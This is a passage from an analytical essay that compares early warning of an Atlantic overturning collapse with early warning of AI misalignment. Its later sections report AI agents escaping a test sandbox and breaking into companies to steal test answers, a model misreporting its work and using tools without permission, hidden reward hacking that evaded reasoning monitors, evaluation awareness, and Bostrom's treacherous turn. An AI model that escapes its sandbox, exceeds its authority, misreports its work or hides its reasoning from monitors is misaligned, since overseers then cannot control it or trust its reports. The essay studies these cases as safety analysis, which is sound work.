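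Ben-Yami and colleagues tested for false alarms by simulating 10,000 records of a system that cannot tip. Each had a downward trend and disturbances that became more persistent over time. The Ditlevsens' method gave a collapse date for every record, and a simpler method that extrapolates autocorrelation gave one for about three-quarters of them. If the circulation resembles this simulated system when it is safe, a date from the first method is no evidence of danger. The second method provides a little. Suppose someone gives a 10% chance that the circulation is heading for collapse, and that the method would certainly produce a date if it were. After seeing a date, the probability is

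0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.75) = 13%

Before estimating a date, the Ditlevsens checked that variance and autocorrelation had risen significantly. This removes some false alarms, but not those caused by more persistent disturbances. Past warnings also give reason for doubt. *Recent and early 20th century destabilization of the subpolar North Atlantic* reports that bivalve shells record two losses of stability in the region, and the overturning circulation did not collapse after the first.

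Collapses can also happen without the expected signal. van Westen, Kliphuis and Dijkstra (2024), in *Physics-based early warning signal shows that AMOC is on tipping course*, slowly added fresh water to a complex climate model until its circulation collapsed. They found that the statistical signals depended heavily on which years they analyzed. Herrera-Marín (2026), in *Memory operator ensembles indicate proximity to criticality in simulated AMOC transitions*, reports that autocorrelation and variance fell instead of rising before a collapse in the same model.

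One possible reason is that a system can tip in several ways. *Predicting tipping points* (2026) distinguishes a stable state that disappears, a random disturbance that pushes the system out of a state that still exists, and a change too fast for the system to follow. Critical slowing down is a sign of the first. A sudden random disturbance may tip the system without warning, and a system that falls behind a rapid change may collapse while its stable state still exists, in which case λ need not approach zero.

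Rapid climate change may put the Atlantic overturning circulation at risk. In simulations by van Westen, Börner and Dijkstra (2026), in *Failure to track a stable AMOC state under rapid climate change*, the circulation survived 5.5°C of warming when carbon dioxide rose by 0.5 ppm a year, but collapsed at about 2°C when carbon dioxide rose by 2.5 ppm a year, close to the recent rate of 2.6. They had first added fresh water to the model, nearly 60 times Greenland's current melt, because its circulation was too stable. With a smaller correction, the circulation recovered under a moderate emissions path, so the 2°C figure is not a reliable threshold for the real ocean.

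Guo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Reversible Atlantic overturning despite continued Greenland ice sheet melt*, found no tipping point in another model. The circulation weakened steadily over as much as 10°C of warming and recovered promptly when the planet cooled. Slowing down is a reason to worry about the circulation, but it can't show that a collapse is coming when models disagree this much.

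### How much time a warning would leave

Longer records allow earlier warnings. *Early warning signals of Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation collapse* (Boulton, Allison and Lenton, 2014) reports up to 250 years of warning in a climate model, but only after about 550 years of monitoring.

The Ditlevsens' figures imply a much shorter warning for the real ocean. In their model, a 50-year window can reliably detect rising variance only from about 59 years before the tipping point. Half of the window lies after the year it describes, so researchers would have the data 25 years later, with 34 years left. Random disturbances could also cause a collapse ahead of time. From about 20 years before the tipping point, the average wait for such a collapse is less than 50 years, so the chance that it happens early is at least

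1 − exp(−20/50) = 33%

The signal also becomes clear late. Because λ depends on the square root of the distance d, it halves only when the system has gone three-quarters of the way to the tipping point. On the Ditlevsens' line from 1924 to 2057, λ halved in about 2024. When it falls to a quarter of its original value, as in the earlier table, only about eight years remain.

Physical signs might give better warning than general statistics. Van Westen and colleagues (2024) proposed monitoring how much fresh water the circulation carries across the Atlantic's southern boundary, which reaches a minimum before the collapse. Herrera-Marín calculates that this gave 29 years' warning in a simulation, and that a new method based on the circulation's structure at different depths gave 77. The new method also gave warning before four other collapses caused by gradual changes, but not before three caused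 by random disturbances. Its timing rule failed a blind test on the circulation's recovery, so the 77-year figure may not apply in other cases.

van Westen and Dijkstra (2026), in *Abrupt Gulf Stream path changes are a precursor to a collapse*, found a more visible sign in a detailed ocean simulation. The Gulf Stream jumped 219 km north within two years, a few decades before the circulation collapsed. Satellites show that the real Gulf Stream has drifted north since 1993, but they have not recorded such a jump.

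Even a correct warning decades ahead might come too late to prevent a collapse, because the ocean responds slowly to greenhouse gases. In one of van Westen and colleagues' 2026 simulations, greenhouse gas concentrations rose along a moderate path until 2100 and then stayed constant, but the circulation began to collapse around 2110. A clear warning in 2100 would have come too late for stopping the rise alone to prevent the collapse.

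Cutting emissions takes time as well. Suppose the tipping point is at a fixed level of warming, 34 years away at the current pace, and that warming keeps in step with total emissions. If countries cut emissions evenly to zero over 40 years, they emit as much as in 20 years at today's rate, and the circulation survives. If they first spend 15 years arguing about whether the alarm is real, the total is

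15 + 40/2 = 35 years' worth of emissions

and they cross the tipping point. Any further delay between emissions and warming would make the real lead time shorter than this calculation suggests.

A warning that came too late to prevent a collapse would still help people prepare. According to Skeptical Science, a collapse could take a century, and its worst effects would arrive long after it became unavoidable. Farmers could change crops and coastal cities could build defenses during that time.

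### ARIA's warning system

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is trying to build a warning system that could inform such decisions. It launched the program in 2025 with an initial £81 million to study both the Greenland ice sheet and the subpolar gyre, a rotating system of currents south of Greenland. ARIA's *Forecasting Tipping Points* now gives a budget of £114 million, a focus on the gyre, and a target of a basic working system by 2030. ARIA plans to combine a network of cheap ocean sensors with forecasts from physical models and AI. Applications for the second phase closed on 2 December 2026.

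The subpolar gyre is a sensible place to start looking for early warning signs. It affects the wider overturning circulation but may have a tipping point of its own, and in some climate models the region cools sharply within about a decade. *Key drivers of large scale changes in North Atlantic* cites estimates of 36.4% and 45.5% for the likelihood of such cooling, from two generations of models. Ben-Yami and colleagues warn that the slowing recovery of subpolar temperatures from disturbances might come from the gyre rather than from the overturning circulation. Better measurements could help distinguish the two.

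The directors of ARIA's program compare their plan to tsunami warning stations and hope to forecast tipping points a decade ahead where possible, according to NationofChange's *UK agency developing early warning system for major climate tipping points* (2025). But tsunami stations detect waves that have already formed, and engineers have many past tsunamis to learn from. By 2030, the program's sensors will have collected only a few years of data, too little to detect critical slowing down, so the system will have to rely on physical models. A decade's notice would also be more useful for adapting to a collapse than for preventing one.

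### Whether the ocean can alter the signal

Measuring the ocean does not change how it behaves, whereas an AI system may act differently if it recognizes a test. Physical processes can still hide a change in the circulation. Ben-Yami and colleagues note that aerosol pollution has probably held back its weakening in recent decades, but researchers can measure such effects and correct for them.

People can change the outcome by responding to a forecast. If governments cut emissions after a warning and the circulation doesn't collapse, nobody will be able to tell from that alone whether the cuts prevented a collapse or the warning was a false alarm.

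## Early warning of AI misalignment

A warning of AI misalignment, like one about the Atlantic, needs a signal that people can measure well, an established link between that signal and the failure, enough lead time, and a system that cannot alter the signal. The last condition may be the hardest for AI developers to meet.

Developers and outside testers mainly watch how fast AI systems are improving, how they behave in tests, what they write while reasoning, and what goes wrong in practice. Faster improvement leaves less time to correct mistakes. The tests check whether a system reports honestly on its own work and stays within its authorized task. Many systems write out their reasoning before they act, and developers search this text for signs of plans that nobody intended.

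### The Hugging Face breach

The clearest warning of 2026 was an accident in July, when OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test. Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) reports that the agents ran on two models, the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype. They broke out of an isolated test environment, reached the internet and entered Hugging Face's production systems to steal the answers to the test. They also broke into a second company, Modal Labs, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*.

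Hugging Face detected the intrusion, contained it and reported it to law enforcement days before OpenAI linked it to its own testing. OpenAI disclosed the breach on 21 July and shut down the prototype. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company paused some frontier training for two weeks while it improved the isolation and monitoring of its training systems. It held back some larger training runs for longer and restarted a large one on 28 August.

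The breach is a high-quality warning signal because it happened outside a test and the victim noticed it independently, but its link to catastrophe is weaker. The agents were trying to get a high score, which OpenAI wanted, by means that OpenAI had not authorized. This did not require a desire for power or a plan that extended beyond the test. It does fit the argument that almost any goal gives a capable system reasons to acquire access and resources. Until then, that argument had rested mainly on theory and artificial experiments.

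The company running the agents learned what they had done after the company they attacked did, which is more worrying than the agents' motive. OpenAI concluded from later tests that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the breach. This is reassuring about those products but not about internal testing, where the newest and most capable models run first. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading AI researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, and 17 of them expected companies or governments to increasingly keep systems with advanced coding or research abilities for internal use. If they are right, outsiders will have fewer chances to notice such failures.

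Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta had seen escapes similar to this breach during internal testing, and that Britain's AI Security Institute documented 19 unsanctioned actions by AI models in cybersecurity tests. Two involved GPT-5.6 Sol, and most of the rest came from Anthropic's Mythos 5. Without the number of test runs, the count doesn't show how often models take such actions. The split between the two models is also weak evidence of which is safer unless the institute tested them equally often.

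### The model that OpenAI shelved

In September 2026 OpenAI canceled the planned October release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026), a report in The Wall Street Journal, says the model was better than its predecessors at completing difficult tasks without human help, but did worse than its immediate predecessor in two areas of alignment. It was not always honest with users about what it had and had not done. It also tended to proceed without asking permission, and sometimes tried to use outside tools and services even when this might be unsafe.

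Comparing a model with its predecessor is a fairly good way to measure such behavior, because a flaw in the tests is likely to affect both. The implications for catastrophic risk are less clear. A model may misreport its work because its training rewarded answers that looked complete, which is very different from plotting to take control. But people who supervise AI agents rely heavily on the agents' own reports. If those reports are unreliable for small tasks, a larger failure will also be harder to notice.

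OpenAI canceled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra and decided to concentrate on making later models safer. Canceling a release does not by itself remove the danger of using a model inside the company, where the July breach began. OpenAI had already introduced alignment tests for the model's predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, that could block internal use. Testing before internal use gives more lead time than testing just before release, though some risk remains during training.

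### What a passed test proves

After the July breach, OpenAI built a test that gave models very hard cybersecurity tasks and an opportunity to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards of the public product, attempted an attack in 56% of runs, while GPT-6 Astra never did. How reassuring this is depends on how a misaligned model would have behaved in the same test.

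Bayes' rule gives the probability that a model is misaligned after it passes:

P(misaligned | pass) = P(pass | misaligned) × P(misaligned) / P(pass)

Suppose someone initially gives a model a 10% chance of being misaligned, and an aligned model would pass the test 99% of the time. The results for three invented tests are:

| Chance that a misaligned model passes | Probability of misalignment after a pass | Probability of misalignment after a failure |
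|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.6% | 91% |
| 44% | 4.7% | 86% |
| 95% | 9.6% | 36% |

If a misaligned model would pass an alignment test 95% of the time, a pass barely changes the estimated probability that the model is misaligned. A pass would lower that probability from 10% to 1% only if the test caught at least 91% of misaligned models. A failure is informative even on the weakest test, because an aligned model would rarely fail. This is a good reason to give GPT-6.1 Astra's poor results more weight than another model's good ones.

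Repeating a test helps if a misaligned model misbehaves at random. A model with GPT-5.6 Sol's tendencies would get through one run without an attempt 44% of the time, but its chance of getting through ten independent runs is only

0.44^10 = 0.03%

Even a modest number of clean runs is therefore strong evidence that GPT-6 Astra does not share this tendency under the test's conditions. But repeating the test doesn't help catch a model that passes because it recognizes the test, since it will probably recognize it again. For such a model, the 95% in the table could hold for a thousand runs as well as for one.

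Researchers call this recognition "evaluation awareness". They often detect it from a model's written reasoning, for example from a remark that a scenario looks artificial. In November 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. In the system card, which reports the model's test results, OpenAI described more signs of evaluation awareness than before. This is not evidence that GPT-6.2 Astra is misaligned, because a model that recognizes a test may behave just as well outside it. But evaluation awareness makes a misaligned model more likely to pass, so every passed test is weaker evidence of alignment, even when the model is perfectly aligned.

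Another limitation of the test modeled on the July breach is that OpenAI had strengthened its alignment training after the breach, with special attention to whether models respected security restrictions. GPT-6 Astra's result is good evidence that this work reduced a known problem, but weaker evidence about failures nobody has seen yet, because developers cannot build a test around an incident that has not happened.

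### Reading a model's reasoning

A model's written reasoning could help with this problem because it may reveal why the model behaved well. A model that follows the rules and mentions them in its reasoning is more reassuring than one that mentions being tested. This evidence is useful only as long as the reasoning reflects how the model actually reaches its decisions, and a training accident at Google showed how easily that connection can weaken.

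During training, models often find reward hacks, which are shortcuts that earn a high score without doing the task as intended. In one small training run, Google accidentally let a penalty for reward hacking depend on what the model wrote in its reasoning. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent during training, but features of the solutions that suggest hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end.

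Anyone who had monitored only the model's reasoning would have thought the problem was shrinking while it grew. If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, there would be 126 at the end for every 100 at the start, and the number the model didn't mention would have risen from about 11 to 46. The reasoning had become much less reliable, but it was still of some use because the model mentioned almost two-thirds of its hacks.

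Google compared this with a similar run in which the reasoning was not visible, and the model's remarks about hacking stayed roughly constant. That makes the penalty the likely cause. The evidence comes from one small run that was not part of any production model, so the exact percentages may not apply elsewhere. It also concerns shortcuts in training tasks, and a model can learn that certain words lower its score without having any long-term plan. Dragan and Popa (2026) use the case in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* to explain why Google does not penalize what its models write in their reasoning.

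This policy protects the signal from one kind of damage, but the signal can weaken in other ways. GPT-6 Astra respected safety restrictions more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did, but eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor. OpenAI acknowledged that the model had more control over what appeared in its reasoning and could sometimes evade monitors under adversarial conditions.

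Researchers can also fail to notice that a signal has weakened. Cheng points out that an older Google model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was unusually good at controlling its written reasoning. Nobody knew this when Google released the model, because the benchmark that measures this ability did not exist yet.

Good behavior in tests and innocent-looking reasoning are not independent evidence, because a model that recognized a test and could control what it wrote might produce both for the same reason. Multiplying their probabilities would therefore count a shared error twice, as it would with the three kinds of evidence on climate sensitivity.

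### The pace of AI progress

Capability trends are harder for a model to distort, because a developer can usually check whether a program runs or a proof is correct. A model could still deliberately underperform, but companies have strong commercial reasons to find out what their models can do. The most detailed study of such a trend came from METR, a testing organization. In 2023, forecasters had chosen METR's findings as something that might change their minds.

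Between August and October 2026, a METR team spent 11 weeks studying whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), the team examined employee surveys and data on computing power, staffing and the performance of released and unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. The team was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain this, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI.

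The measurement is uncertain. Different ways of analyzing the benchmarks gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, and including other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. To see what this means for lead time, suppose that AI systems would have become too capable for current safety methods after three more years of progress at the old pace. The time left would be:

at 1.1 times the old pace: 36 / 1.1 = 33 months

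at twice the old pace: 36 / 2 = 18 months

at 2.9 times the old pace: 36 / 2.9 = 12 months

AI might also speed up safety research, which would make the lost months matter less. But METR's estimate applies to well-defined tasks, and much of alignment research is working out what to measure. Safety research seems likely to speed up less than work on making models more capable, though the 2026 evidence is inconclusive.

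The rapid improvement in AI models affects how soon a hidden alignment problem could become dangerous, but it does not show that any model is misaligned. A rapidly improving model could have exactly the goals its developers intended. Similarly, the speed of warming affects how soon the Atlantic circulation might reach a tipping point, but does not reveal where that point is.

The public also sees this trend late and incompletely. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone who looked only at released models could still argue for a single jump followed by the old rate of progress, but the unreleased models rule this out. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic, which had the right to redact non-public information, removed most of the evidence METR found most informative.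 Anthropic said this evidence could help other developers move faster. METR also acknowledged that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

A developer can therefore alter a warning signal even if its models do not. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares two versions of a report Anthropic wrote in August. In the public version, Anthropic put the speedup from AI at a factor of less than 2. In the private version, it said the overall figure could plausibly be above 2, although it thought its central estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. The public statement was accurate on that indicator, but "about 2" would have been more informative.

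METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from its models as of 15 July was low, but METR thought those models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The review came out on 5 November, 16 weeks after the date it assessed. If progress were twice as fast as before, those 16 weeks would contain about 32 weeks of progress at the earlier rate. On 10 November, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold in its safety policy for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models rather than on what it had observed.

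Google's October report, by contrast, found no significant overall acceleration of its own AI research, although AI was automating parts of the work. The difference may be real, or the two companies may be measuring different things. Either way, an industry-wide average would be a poor warning signal, because one developer moving too fast is enough to create the danger.

### Whether smaller failures will come first

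Toby Ord and some members of the 2026 expert panel expected near misses or smaller accidents to prompt protective action before a catastrophe. This is plausible because clumsy systems come before skillful ones, companies run huge numbers of agents, and a misaligned system that tried to gain control would often misjudge its chances. People would then see several failed attempts before a successful one.

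Nick Bostrom gave the main argument against relying on early warnings in *Superintelligence*. A misaligned system that understands its situation has a reason to cooperate while people can still shut it down, and to act against them only once they can't. Bostrom called this switch a treacherous turn. Until then, more intelligent systems might look steadily safer, and developers would take their good record as a reason to give them more freedom. People could also lose control gradually, without any event that looked like an accident.

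Much depends on how similar successive systems are. Suppose developers build ten misaligned systems in a row, and each has a 20% chance of acting too early and giving itself away. If the systems are independent, the chance of at least one warning is

1 − 0.8^10 = 89%

If instead they all share the same tendencies, so that either all of them act too early or none does, the chance stays at 20%. Systems that help train their own successors could pass on such tendencies, so shared tendencies become more plausible as AI takes over more AI research. But developers change their training methods between models, and GPT-6.1 Astra's poor results after GPT-6 Astra's good ones suggest that alignment can vary a lot even between closely related models.

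Smaller failures have now happened, so the dispute is partly about whether people will respond well to them. In some respects they responded quickly in 2026. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the July breach was the first he had felt "viscerally". Within ten days of OpenAI's disclosure, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a statement asking the US government to support international tools for slowing AI development. OpenAI interrupted valuable training runs and later gave up a release, at some commercial cost.

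Other facts support the more pessimistic view. The employees' statement did not ask any company to slow down at the time, and its signatories said competition would put a company that slowed down alone at too great a disadvantage. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic insisted in August that its safeguards were good enough for it to continue at full speed, days before OpenAI announced that it was pausing some work. The two companies had seen many of the same incidents and drew opposite conclusions. Their models and safeguards differ, so both could have been right, but outsiders had no agreed standard for judging this.

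Governments and companies could agree in advance on red lines, limits that would trigger a major response if an AI system crossed them. The researchers Field and colleagues interviewed were divided on this idea, while almost all favored measures to make AI development more transparent. Transparency would make warnings easier to see, but without an agreed response, people could argue again after each incident about whether it called for action. Red lines would shorten that argument, but the limits could be wrong, and companies could have a reason not to look for violations.

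In 2026, AI systems repeatedly exceeded their authority where people could see it, which supports the view that some failures will appear early. The year provided much less evidence that such failures will prompt enough action. The main responses came from individual companies and lasted weeks or months. OpenAI, for example, released GPT-6.2 Astra about seven weeks after it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. That may have been long enough to fix the problems its tests had found, but a problem that a model shows only outside tests could remain after any number of such pauses.
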